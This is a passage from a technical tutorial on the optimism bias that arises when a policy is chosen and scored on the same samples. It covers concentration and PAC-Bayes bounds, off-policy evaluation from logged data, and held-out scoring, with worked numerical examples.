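The gap averaged over $k$ equal situations is the same as the gap in one of them, so the last expression is the gap in the policy's average reward. This gap grows like $\sqrt{k/N}$.

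| Situations, $k$ | Samples per situation | Average gap | Measured reward | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.509 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.028 | 0.528 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.089 | 0.589 | 0.5 |

To keep the gap constant while multiplying the situations by 100, the analyst would need 100 times as many samples. The extreme case is 1,000 situations with one sample each. The policy then picks whichever coin came up heads and fails to earn a measured reward of 1 only when both show tails. Its measured reward averages 0.75, so the gap is exactly 0.25. (The normal approximation, which is poor for a single toss, gives 0.28.)

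The number of policies grows much faster than the gap. With 100 situations there are $2^{100}$ policies, more than $10^{30}$. The $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ bound from the single-choice case depends on the logarithm of the number of options, and the logarithm of $2^k$ is proportional to $k$, so the bound again grows like $\sqrt k$. A concentration inequality for the running example uses the same count of policies.

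If the samples came from a log, each would show the reward of only one action. Each action would then have half as many observations, and every gap in the table would be about $\sqrt2$ times as large. With $K$ equally good actions that share the log evenly, the average gap is $c_K\,\sigma\sqrt{kK/N}$, where $c_K$ is again the average of the highest of $K$ standard normal errors. Doubling either the number of situations or the number of actions halves the observations of each action in each situation, but adding actions also increases $c_K$.

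Situations are rarely equally common. If situation $j$ makes up a share $p_j$ of both the samples and the future cases, the average gap in the coin example becomes

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{\pi N}}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sqrt{p_j}.$$

When one of ten situations has 91% of the cases and the other nine have 1% each, the gap is 0.017, compared with 0.028 for an even split. The nine rare situations cover only 9% of the cases but cause about half of the gap, because the policy's choice in each one is based on only ten samples.

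Large data sets often have few records for many of the situations a policy acts on, so the total number of records gives little idea of how precise the estimate behind each decision is. *Optimization in the Small-Data, Large-Scale Regime* (Gupta, 2021) cites a collection of 25 million ratings of 62,000 films. That averages about 400 ratings per film, yet 60% of the films have ten or fewer. At a large online retailer, half the product types sold, even in the most popular categories, had fewer than ten sales in the last quarter.

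### When finer situations help and when they hurt

In the coin example, a finer policy does no damage because all policies are equally good. Suppose instead that a hospital tests two methods of reading scans on the same 1,000 scans. Method A is right 60% of the time and method B 50%, with independent errors. The analyst lets the policy depend on the last digit of the scan's file number, which gives ten situations, or on the last two digits, which gives 100. File numbers are unrelated to the scans, so A is the better method in every situation.

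| Situations | Measured accuracy | Expected accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.602 | 0.592 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.647 | 0.567 | 0.080 |

The measured accuracy rises as the expected accuracy falls, so an analyst who compared the three policies by their scores would prefer the worst one. The gap also grows faster than $\sqrt k$ at first. With all 1,000 scans in one situation, A's measured lead has a standard deviation 4.5 times smaller than A's true lead, and B almost never wins. Dividing the scans among more situations makes the measured lead in each one noisier, until many of the choices depend on chance.

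Sorting by age helps in the clinic with 60 patients, because B is better for the middle group. Under the two-action formula, a policy that chooses a treatment for each age group has an average measured reward of about 0.635 and an expected reward of 0.565. Choosing one treatment for everyone from the same patients gives about 0.590 and 0.547. The policy based on age is therefore better by 1.8 percentage points but appears better by 4.6. The gap between measured and expected reward is 7.0 points for the policy based on age and 4.3 points for the single treatment. (It was 15 in the trial described earlier.) Comparing a personalised policy with a uniform one on the samples used to choose both therefore exaggerates the benefit of personalising.

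### A hundred items with three samples each

Gupta and colleagues give an example of a policy that acts on many situations by choosing which of 100 items to include. Including item $j$ earns its true reward $\mu_j$, and leaving it out earns nothing. The true reward is 1 for 14 of the items and −1 for the other 86. The decision-maker sees three samples per item, each with normally distributed noise of variance 2, and includes every item with a positive sample mean.

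Over a million simulations, the measured total averaged 18.36 and the true total averaged 2.97, a difference of 15.39. The best possible policy includes the 14 good items and earns 14. The average measured total is 4.36 above that (the optimism over the best), and the average true total is 11.03 below it (the regret).

The covariance identity reproduces the difference. Let $s$ be the standard error of an item's sample mean, here $\sqrt{2/3}\approx0.816$. The policy includes the item when $\mu+e>0$, so the item's contribution to the gap is

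$$\mathbb{E}\big[e\,\mathbb{1}[e>-\mu]\big]=\int_{-\mu}^{\infty}\frac{e}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac es\right)de=s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right).$$

The two-action formula applies here too, because the second action is to leave the item out, and its reward of zero is known exactly. For $\mu=1$, the ratio $\mu/s$ is 1.225 and $\varphi(1.225)$ is 0.188, so the item contributes $0.816\times0.188=0.1539$. An item with $\mu=-1$ contributes the same amount because the normal density is symmetric. A hundred such items contribute 15.39.

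On average, each good item contributes as much to the gap as each bad item. The policy includes a good item 89% of the time, and its measured reward is then too high by 0.17 on average. The policy includes a bad item only 11% of the time, but its measured reward is then too high by 1.39 on average, because only a large error can make a reward of −1 look positive. The policy includes an average of 12.5 good items and 9.5 bad ones. The 86 bad items account for 13.2 of the total gap of 15.39.

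With 1,000 items in the same proportions and three samples of each, the measured total would average about 184 and the true total about 30. Adding items would not improve the decisions. Gupta reports a theorem for a similar setting in which the true rewards are 1 or −1 and each estimate has an error of standard deviation 1. For every method of choosing, there is a case in which it earns less than 84.2% of what it could earn if the true rewards were known, and adding items does not remove this limit.

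More samples per item reduce the gap. With eight samples, the formula gives a total gap of 2.70, or 23% of the true total of 11.7. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' finding that the measured total is at least 23% too high whenever the signal-to-noise ratio is below 2. The ratio here, the variance of the true rewards across items divided by the variance of one item's error, is 0.72 with three samples per item and 1.9 with eight. Gupta and colleagues cite a judgement that ratios above 1 are rare in noisy observational data and that 0.25 is more typical. By that standard, three samples per item is a fairly favourable case, but it is still too few for leave-one-out cross-validation, which in this example estimates the true total to be below zero.

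### Acting only where the estimate looks best

Many policies act in a limited number of situations, because of a budget or because the decision-maker wants strong evidence first. Suppose acting has zero value in each of 100 situations, and the estimates of that value have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The policy acts in the $m$ situations with the highest estimates.

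| Situations selected, $m$ | Average error per selected situation | Total gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 17 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 40 |
| 90 | 0.19 | 17 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The average error falls steadily as the policy acts in more situations. Russo and Zou prove an upper bound on it, which is $\sqrt{2\ln(100/m)}$ in this example and also reaches zero when $m=100$. The total error rises to about 40 when the policy acts in half the situations, then falls back to zero when it acts in all of them.

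The totals for 10 and 90 are equal because all 100 errors add up to zero on average, so the errors of the situations the policy keeps balance those of the situations it drops. Dropping the ten worst-looking situations inflates the total by as much as keeping only the ten best-looking, though it spreads the error over nine times as many situations.

Acting in all 100 situations by default involves no selection. Each $x_j$ equals 1 regardless of the samples, so every covariance is zero. A school system that decided before its study to use a new teaching method in every district can add up the measured benefits without bias, even if many of the individual figures are badly wrong. The action must also be fixed, because a policy that acts everywhere but uses the samples to pick between two treatments is still selecting in each situation, like the policy in the coin example.

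Companies that run many online experiments face the same problem, except that they select changes by a threshold instead of picking a fixed number. They launch the changes that tested well and add up the measured gains. Xu and colleagues cite Lee and Shen (2018), who showed that summing only the statistically significant effects inflates the estimate of their overall impact. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), the bias in a selected effect grows with the threshold and the noise in the estimate, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger.

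A higher selection threshold makes each selected effect more exaggerated but can make the estimated total more accurate. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that have no effect, again with a standard error of 1. If it launches every change with a positive estimate, it launches about 50 and overestimates each by 0.80 on average, so it overestimates their total effect by about 40. If it requires an estimate above 1.645, the usual one-sided 5% test, it launches about five and overestimates each by 2.06 on average, so it overestimates the total by about 10.

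Selection is most harmful when some estimates are much noisier than others. Gupta gives an example with a very large number of items, restated here in terms of rewards. Half the items have a true reward of 1, estimated with an error of standard deviation 1. The other half are worthless, with a true reward of 0 and an error of standard deviation 10. A decision-maker who must pick 1% of the items, and picks those with the highest estimates, selects almost only worthless ones. An item needs an estimate above about 20.5 to be in the top 1%. About one worthless item in 50 exceeds that by luck, while a good item would need an error of more than 19 standard deviations. The selected items have an average estimate of about 24 and an average true reward of zero. Picking at random would have given an average true reward of 0.5.

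### Variation from run to run

In any one data set, the excess of measured over expected reward can be well above or below the gap. In the 100-item example, the excess is the sum of each item's error times its decision, and these products are independent across items. Their means add up to the gap, 15.39, and their variances add up to 23.3, so the excess in one data set has a standard deviation of 4.8, or 31% of the gap.

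With 10,000 items in the same proportions, both the average gap and its variance are 100 times as large. The average gap is 1,539 and the standard deviation is 48, about 3% of the gap. In general, with a fixed number of samples per situation, the total gap grows like $k$ and its fluctuations like $\sqrt k$, so the relative variation shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$. As $k$ grows, the average error per situation therefore settles near the average gap per situation instead of near zero.

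In the coin example, the total number of samples is fixed, and the standard deviation of the measured reward is the same for any number of situations. When two equally good actions have independent errors with standard deviation $s$, the error of the higher-scoring one has variance $(1-1/\pi)s^2$. With $k$ situations, $s^2$ equals $0.25k/N$, and averaging over the situations divides the variance by $k$. The factor $k$ cancels, so the standard deviation is 0.013 for every $k$ in the table. Over the same range, the gap rises from 0.009 to 0.089. With one situation, the measured reward is below the expected reward in about a quarter of runs, when both actions score below 0.5. With 100 situations, the gap is almost seven standard deviations above zero, so the measured reward is almost never too low.

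This analysis requires the errors in different situations to be mostly independent. If every estimate in a study relied on the same faulty test, they would all share its error, and adding situations would not average it out. Budgets and other constraints can also make the decisions depend on one another. Gupta and colleagues show that the estimate they use to correct the score still varies little relative to the total reward if replacing the data for one item changes few of the other decisions.

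Totals over many situations can therefore be precise even when the individual estimates are not. Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, use this to ask whether any policy beats giving everyone the same treatment. For a specially constructed case with very many patient types, they prove that one sample per type and treatment is enough to show that such a policy exists. Identifying one takes more samples per type, and the number needed grows with the number of types, at least for methods that favour types with stronger measured effects.

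The size of the gap can be easier to learn than the right action in each situation. When the gap in a single large data set is close to the average gap across data sets, an accurate estimate of that average is also accurate for the single data set. In the 100-item example, Gupta and colleagues' correction lowers the average measured total from 18.36 to 2.95, close to the true total of 2.97, although with three samples per item the policy still includes nine or ten bad items.

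## How do concentration inequalities correct for the choice?

The gaps calculated so far depend on the true rewards, which an analyst with only the samples does not know. A concentration inequality limits the probability that a sample average is far from its expectation, whatever the true rewards are. An analyst can use it to turn a measured reward into a lower bound on the expected reward that holds with a stated probability. The best-known version, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, requires only that the samples are independent and the rewards have known limits.

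### One policy, fixed in advance

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and someone settles on a policy $\pi$ before collecting $N$ samples. Hoeffding's inequality then says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\pi)-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives it in three steps, given here in terms of rewards:

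- For independent rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma gives $\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tN(\hat V-V)}\big]\le e^{Nt^2/8}$ for every $t>0$.
- A positive quantity exceeds $c$ times its mean with probability at most $1/c$ (Markov's inequality). Hence $\Pr(\hat V-V>s)\le e^{Nt^2/8-Nts}$.
- The right-hand side is smallest at $t=4s$, where it equals $e^{-2Ns^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ gives the deduction.

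With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$), the deduction is 0.039. If the rewards are fair coin tosses, a deduction of 0.026 would be enough under the normal approximation. Hoeffding's figure is larger because the exponential in the second step overstates the chance of a large error.

The inequality does not cover a policy chosen with the same samples that score it. The first step of its proof, like the proof that a fixed policy's score is unbiased, requires the policy to stay the same when the samples are redrawn. In the running example, two actions are equally good in every situation and 1,000 samples choose between them, so every policy has an expected reward of 0.5. If the analyst subtracts 0.039 from the winner's measured reward, the supposed lower bound is above 0.5 in about 1% of repetitions with one situation, 21% with ten, and nearly all with 100.

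Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives a more extreme case. In a school of $2n$ students, the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or odd day. The candidate rules are all possible assignments of "even" and "odd" to the IDs. After a sample of $n$ students, some rule fits every one of them. That rule only reproduces the sampled students' answers, and at least half the students were not sampled, so on average it is wrong for at least a quarter of the school. With $n=1{,}000$, applying Hoeffding's inequality as if the rule had been fixed before sampling would have put its error rate below 3.9%.

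### A bound for every policy at once

The analyst makes the guarantee hold for all candidate policies simultaneously, so that it also holds for whichever one is chosen. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With $M$ candidates, the analyst allows each floor a failure probability of $\delta/M$. The probability that at least one floor is too high is then at most $M\times\delta/M=\delta$.

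With $K$ actions and a free choice in each of $k$ situations, there are $M=K^k$ policies, and $\ln(M/\delta)=k\ln K+\ln(1/\delta)$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat\pi)-\sqrt{\frac{k\ln K+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

Alquier calls the logarithm of the number of candidates "the price to pay" for learning which is best. The guarantee holds however the analyst chose the policy, as long as it was among the $K^k$ candidates. It covers the policy with the highest score, the runner-up, and a policy picked after looking through the data.

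The table applies the formula to the running example at 95% confidence. The last column gives the deduction that would fail in exactly 5% of repetitions under the normal approximation.

| Choice | Deduction from the bound | Actual average gap | Deduction that fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed policy) | 0.039 | 0 | 0.026 |
| 1 situation | 0.043 | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| 10 situations | 0.070 | 0.028 | 0.050 |
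| 100 situations | 0.190 | 0.089 | 0.111 |

When there are many situations, $k\ln K$ is much larger than $\ln(1/\delta)$, so the deduction grows like $\sqrt{k/N}$, as the gap does. The confidence level then has little effect. With 100 situations, raising it from 95% to 99.9% increases the deduction only from 0.190 to 0.195. Bringing the deduction back down to 0.039 would take about 24,000 samples.

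The bound is larger than the gap partly because a guarantee has to allow for unlucky samples, while the gap is an average. The last column also allows for unlucky samples, and with 100 situations the bound is still 1.7 times the value there. This remaining difference comes from the union bound, which adds the policies' failure probabilities as if no two policies ever failed together. Two policies that differ in one situation out of 100 share 990 of their 1,000 rewards, so when one score is much too high, the other almost always is too. If the $2^{100}$ policies had independent errors, the highest score would be about 0.18 too high on average, and the deduction of 0.190 would be nearly exact.

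In the clinic's trial, the chosen policy's measured reward of 0.70 is an average over 30 patients. With $k=3$ and $K=2$, the deduction is 0.29 and the floor is 0.41. The policy's expected reward is 0.55.

### A floor is a poor forecast

The clinic can report, with 95% confidence, that its new policy cures at least 41% of patients. If its old practice were known to cure 35%, this bound would be enough to show an improvement. But it would be a mistake to plan for a cure rate of 41%.

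In the running example with 100 situations, the floor is 0.101 too low on average, while the uncorrected score is 0.089 too high. With one situation or ten, the floor is also further from the truth on average than the uncorrected score. Nearly every floor is too low, so the errors accumulate when floors are added together. A health service that summed the floors from 50 clinics would get a total far below what it should expect.

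A policy's floor also depends on how many relevant samples there are. If two policies have the same measured reward, the one with fewer relevant samples has the lower floor because the analyst knows less about it, not necessarily because it is worse.

### Sharing out the failure probability unevenly

The analyst doesn't have to allow every policy the same failure probability. Seldin describes a weighted version, often called Occam's razor, in which each policy gets a weight $p(\pi)$ before anyone sees the samples, and the weights add up to at most 1. The deduction for policy $\pi$ is then

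$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p(\pi))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

Suppose an analyst with 100 situations gives a weight of 1/4 to each of the two policies that take a single action in every situation, and divides the remaining 1/2 equally among all $2^{100}$ policies. If one of those two policies wins, its deduction falls from 0.190 to 0.047. For any other winner, the deduction rises to 0.191. The analyst can therefore favour a few simple policies while barely increasing the deduction for the rest, provided that the weights were fixed beforehand.

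### Using the observed variance

Hoeffding's deduction is the same whether the rewards vary a lot or hardly at all. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a bound that uses the sample variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the policy's own rewards. For a fixed policy, the deduction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)} .$$

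The first term shrinks with the standard deviation of the rewards, and the second falls like $1/N$, faster than $1/\sqrt N$. For a choice among $M$ policies, $\ln(2M/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$. Older bounds of this type, by Bernstein and Bennett, need the true variance, which the analyst rarely knows.

The improvement is large for rare rewards. Suppose a fixed policy for showing advertisements has a measured click rate of 1% over 10,000 visitors. Hoeffding's deduction is 1.2 percentage points, so the floor is below zero. Maurer and Pontil's deduction is 0.36 points, so the floor is 0.64%. Even if the policy was chosen because it had the highest measured click rate of the 1,024 ways to assign two advertisements to ten types of visitor, the floor is still 0.29%.

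For the coin tosses in the running example, the newer bound gives a larger deduction for a fixed policy, 0.052 compared with 0.039, because a fair coin has the largest variance possible for rewards between 0 and 1. Rewards that average close to 0 or 1 cannot vary much. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) points out that Hoeffding's original paper already contained a sharper inequality that uses this fact, with a deduction of order $1/N$ for a rule that makes no errors on its samples. With the sharper inequality, a fixed policy that succeeds on all 1,000 samples has a floor of 0.997, compared with 0.961 from the usual form of Hoeffding's inequality.

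### Infinitely many policies

Suppose the clinic gives treatment B to everyone above a cut-off age and A to the rest, instead of sorting patients into three types. The cut-off could be any number, so there are infinitely many policies and $\ln M$ is infinite. But a cut-off can split 1,000 patients of different ages in only 1,001 ways, and two cut-offs that split them the same way have the same score.

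Vapnik and Chervonenkis built a theory on this observation around 1970. The VC dimension of a class of two-action policies is the largest number of situations on which the class contains every possible pattern of actions. The class of all two-action policies on $k$ situations has VC dimension $k$. The cut-off policies have VC dimension 1, because none of them gives B to the younger of two patients and A to the older. A class of VC dimension $v$ produces at most $(eN/v)^v$ patterns on $N$ samples if $N\ge v$, so the logarithm in the bound is roughly $v\ln N$.

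With more than two actions, the Natarajan dimension replaces the VC dimension. *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) defines it as the size of the largest set of situations for which two reference rules meet two conditions. The rules must disagree on every situation in the set, and for every subset, the class must contain a policy that follows the first rule on that subset and the second rule on the rest. For policies that choose by a linear score of $d$ features, the dimension is at most $d$, however many actions there are.

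These dimensions also limit what any learning method can achieve. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) proves that every learning method has regret of at least order $\sqrt{D/N}$ on some problem, where $D$ is the Natarajan dimension, so no better analysis could remove the square-root growth in $D$ from worst-case regret.

But the constants in such bounds can be very large. The set of patterns depends on the sample, so the proofs compare the sample with an imaginary second one and count patterns on both together, which loosens the result. With cut-off policies, two equally good treatments and 1,000 patients, the true gap is about 0.017, but Maurer and Pontil's bound for infinite classes deducts 0.43.

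Rademacher complexity often does better because it takes account of how much the policies overlap. To calculate it, give each sample a random sign, $s_i=+1$ or $-1$, and find the policy whose rewards happen to match the signs best:

$$\mathcal{R}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\pi \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N s_i\,r_i(\pi(x_i))\Big].$$

The signs are random noise, so $\mathcal R$ measures how well the class can fit noise. A standard theorem gives a deduction of $2\mathcal{R}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2N}$. For the cut-off policies, $\mathcal{R}$ is about 0.017 and the deduction is 0.073, a little more than for ten free choices. For 100 free choices, $\mathcal R$ is 0.089, equal to the gap, but the factor of 2 in the theorem makes the deduction 0.217, which is larger than the simple union bound gives. An analyst who estimates $\mathcal R$ from the samples must deduct somewhat more.

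van Erven, Mayo and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction*, combine the two ideas to bound how far the average loss of any linear policy on $N$ sampled situations can be from its expectation. With ten features, two actions, losses of at most 1 in size and 100,000 samples, their margin at 95% confidence is 0.11.

### What the weights do on logged data

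If the earlier policy gave every action a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the rewards after inverse propensity weighting lie between 0 and $1/\varepsilon$, so Hoeffding's deduction grows by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$. If the clinic had tossed a coin for each of its 60 patients, the deduction from 0.70 would have been 0.41 instead of 0.29. A bound based on the variance grows mainly like $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, because the variance of a weighted reward is at most $1/\varepsilon$. The factor $1/\varepsilon$ also appears in regret bounds. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018) quotes a bound by Kitagawa and Tetenov, for weighted data and two actions, of order $(B/\varepsilon)\sqrt{v/N}$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward and $v$ is the VC dimension.

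The most interesting new policies often differ most from the old one, and so have the most extreme weights. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021) argue that standard inequalities are unsuited to such cases. They divide the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 but introduces some bias, and derive a lower bound for the result. The gap between the estimate and the bound depends on something close to the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. If a new policy always takes an action that the old one took one time in twenty, about 50 of 1,000 records match, and the effective sample size is the number of matches.

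Another approach is to shrink the large weights. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, replace each weighted reward $w_ir_i$ by $\ln(1+\lambda w_ir_i)/\lambda$, which is always smaller, and choose $\lambda>0$ in advance. A short argument gives a floor that requires no upper limit on the weights. For a fixed policy, $w_ir_i$ averages $V$, so the product of the $N$ independent factors $1+\lambda w_ir_i$ averages $(1+\lambda V)^N$. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds $(1+\lambda V)^N/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms and using $\ln(1+\lambda V)\le\lambda V$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

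$$V\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\lambda N}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^N\ln(1+\lambda w_ir_i)-\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

Suppose 25 of the 50 matching records above show a reward of 1 and the rest show 0. Each success has weight 20, so the weighted estimate is 0.5. For a fixed policy at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's lower bound is −0.27, Maurer and Pontil's is 0.06, and the smoothed bound is 0.29 with $\lambda=1/\sqrt N$. For a choice among $K^k$ policies, the analyst adds $k\ln K$ to $\ln(1/\delta)$ as before.

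Sakhi and colleagues found the same ordering in experiments that turned a classification data set into logged data. With 256 records, an empirical Bernstein bound guaranteed 8% of a good policy's true reward, and the smoothed bound guaranteed 64%. With 16,384 records, they guaranteed 86% and 97%. These bounds are for a single policy and don't correct for choosing it.

### How much the choice depends on the noise

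Counting policies treats every choice as if it depended entirely on luck. Russo and Zou instead measure how much the choice depends on the errors. Their measure is mutual information, $I$, which is zero if knowing the estimates tells nothing about which option won, and otherwise grows with how much it tells. If $p(x,y)$ is the joint probability of two quantities,

$$I=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} .$$

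Here $x$ stands for the full set of estimates and $y$ for the choice. Suppose each estimate is an average of $n$ samples, and the errors of single samples have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\big|\text{bias of the chosen estimate}\big|\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}} .$$

This limits the average gap, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee for a single data set.

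The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let $\mathrm{KL}_a$ be the divergence between the distribution of the estimates in repetitions that option $a$ wins and their distribution over all repetitions. A standard inequality by Donsker and Varadhan implies that, for any $\lambda>0$,

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[e_a\mid a\text{ wins}]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}_a+\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2n} .$$

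With the best $\lambda$, option $a$'s estimate is too high by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}_a/n}$ on average when it wins. Averaging this bound over the options, weighted by their probabilities of winning, gives the result, because the same weighted average of $\mathrm{KL}_a$ is $I$, and the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. The same argument with the signs reversed bounds the bias from below.

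Several familiar results follow from this one formula:

- If the analyst fixes the choice in advance, or makes it on separate data, then $I=0$ and there is no bias.
- If the analyst picks the highest of $m$ equally good options with independent errors, the estimates determine the choice completely. Each option wins equally often, so $I=\ln m$ and the bias is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$, the same logarithmic bound as for a single choice.
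- If the analyst reports one of the top $m_0$ options at random, the estimates narrow the choice down only to $m_0$ candidates. Then $I=\ln m-\ln m_0$, and the average bias of the top $m_0$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(m/m_0)/n}$.

For the top 10 of 100 options, whose estimates are 1.73 standard errors too high on average, the last bound is 2.15.

A choice among $M$ outcomes can carry at most $\ln M$ of information, so for a choice among $K^k$ policies $I\le k\ln K$. Rewards between 0 and 1 satisfy the condition on the tails with $\sigma=1/2$, which gives

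$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{k\ln K}{2N}} .$$

This is the union bound's deduction without the confidence term. In the running example, it is 0.019, 0.059 and 0.186 for 1, 10 and 100 situations, about 2.1 times the true gap in each case.

The information $I$ can be far below this limit when some actions really are better. In the scan-reading example, the better method usually scores higher, so the choice varies less from one data set to the next. With ten situations, $I$ is at most about 2.7, compared with a limit of 6.9, and the bound on the gap falls from 0.059 to 0.037. The true gap is 0.010. But the analyst can't calculate $I$ without knowing the true accuracies, so can safely deduct only the amount based on $k\ln K$.

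### Bounds that depend on how far the policy moved

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") also replace the count of policies with a measure of how much selection took place, but one that the analyst can calculate. Before seeing the samples, the analyst fixes a prior $P$, a probability distribution over policies. Afterwards, the analyst picks another distribution $Q$ and, for each new case, draws a policy from $Q$ and follows it. In one common form, the deduction from the average measured reward under $Q$ is

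$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

If $Q$ puts all its weight on one policy, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(\pi))$, as in the weighted union bound. Spreading the weight over several policies reduces the divergence. Seldin notes that when two rules score about equally well, we don't need to commit to one of them.

In the running example with 100 situations and a uniform prior, the expected reward is 0.5 whether the policy always takes the better-looking action or takes it only three times in four. Always taking it gives a measured reward of 0.589, and subtracting the deduction of 0.195 leaves a floor of 0.394. Taking it three times in four lowers the measured reward to 0.545, but the divergence falls from 69 to 13 and the deduction to 0.101, so the floor rises to 0.444.

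For logged data, the earlier policy is a natural prior. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) gives this as one reason to use PAC-Bayes bounds for learning from logs. Another reason it gives is that the usual complexity measures are the same for every policy in a class, whereas the divergence is small for a policy close to a well-chosen prior. With the earlier policy as the prior, a new policy that differs little from it can have a small deduction even if it comes from a very large class.

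Many of these bounds contain a tuning parameter that the analyst must set before seeing the data, although its best value depends on the data. Gouverneur, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025), in *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits*, remove it by dividing the possible values of the divergence into intervals, finding the best parameter for each, and applying a union bound over the intervals. Their Hoeffding version has a deduction of

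$$\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(4\pi/3\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14…. They also state a Bernstein version that grows like $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, but its conditions exclude most real data sets. At 95% confidence they require $N\varepsilon$ to be below about 0.25, and the deduction is then larger than the whole range of rewards.

Other recent work relaxes the assumptions about the data. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) derives a lower bound for treatment rules when the recorded reward is an uncertain measure of the outcome that matters. In reinforcement learning, consecutive samples depend on one another, so the inequalities for independent samples don't apply. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this dependence by including the time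 the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. Its guarantees are informative for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used learning algorithm, on simulated control tasks.

Sakhi and colleagues measured how far such a guarantee falls below the true improvement over the earlier policy. In 200 simulated problems, they learned policies from logged data by optimizing a PAC-Bayes version of their smoothed bound. On average, the bound guaranteed 26% of the largest possible improvement, and the learned policies achieved 37%.

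## Does scoring on held-out samples remove the gap?

An analyst can choose the policy with some of the samples and score it on the held-out rest. This removes the gap for that policy, as long as the held-out samples had no influence on the choice. However, the policy is then built from fewer samples, and its score varies more.

### Why the held-out score is unbiased

Suppose the clinic chooses its policy with 30 of its 60 patients and scores it on the other 30. Write $\hat\pi$ for the chosen policy and $\hat V_H$ for measured reward on the held-out patients. Once the results of the first 30 are in, $\hat\pi$ is as fixed as "A for everyone" was before the trial. The proof for a fixed policy therefore applies:

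$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_H(\hat\pi)\,\big|\,\text{samples that chose }\hat\pi\big]=V(\hat\pi).$$

Averaging both sides over the samples used to choose the policy gives a gap of zero. The covariance formula also gives zero, because an error in a held-out reward cannot affect a decision based on other patients' data. This holds for any number of situations and any method of choosing the policy.

Logged data must meet the same condition. *A Practical Guide of Off-Policy Evaluation for Bandit Problems* (Kato, Abe and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways to meet it when the policy comes from data. The analyst can split the records at random, choose the policy with old records and score it on newer ones, or go through the records in order and use each one to score the policy built from all the earlier ones. The third method uses almost every record both to build policies and to score them, but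 the result is the average reward of a sequence of policies, including early ones built from very few records.

Under the two-action formula, choosing the clinic's policy with 30 patients instead of all 60 lowers its average expected reward only slightly, from 0.565 to 0.557. If the clinic then adopts the policy chosen with all 60, the held-out score is too low for that policy by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the ordinary measured reward is too high by 7.0 points. Noise is a bigger problem, because only about 15 of the 30 held-out patients received the treatment that the policy assigns, which gives the held-out score a standard error of about 13 points.

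The same trade-off affects guaranteed floors. A held-out score needs only Hoeffding's deduction for a single policy, but that deduction is based on fewer samples. In the running example, with 500 of the 1,000 samples held out, the deduction is 0.055 and the floor averages 0.445 for any number of situations. The union bound on all 1,000 samples gives an average floor of 0.458 with ten situations and 0.399 with 100. Splitting therefore gives the better guarantee only when the policy makes many separate choices.

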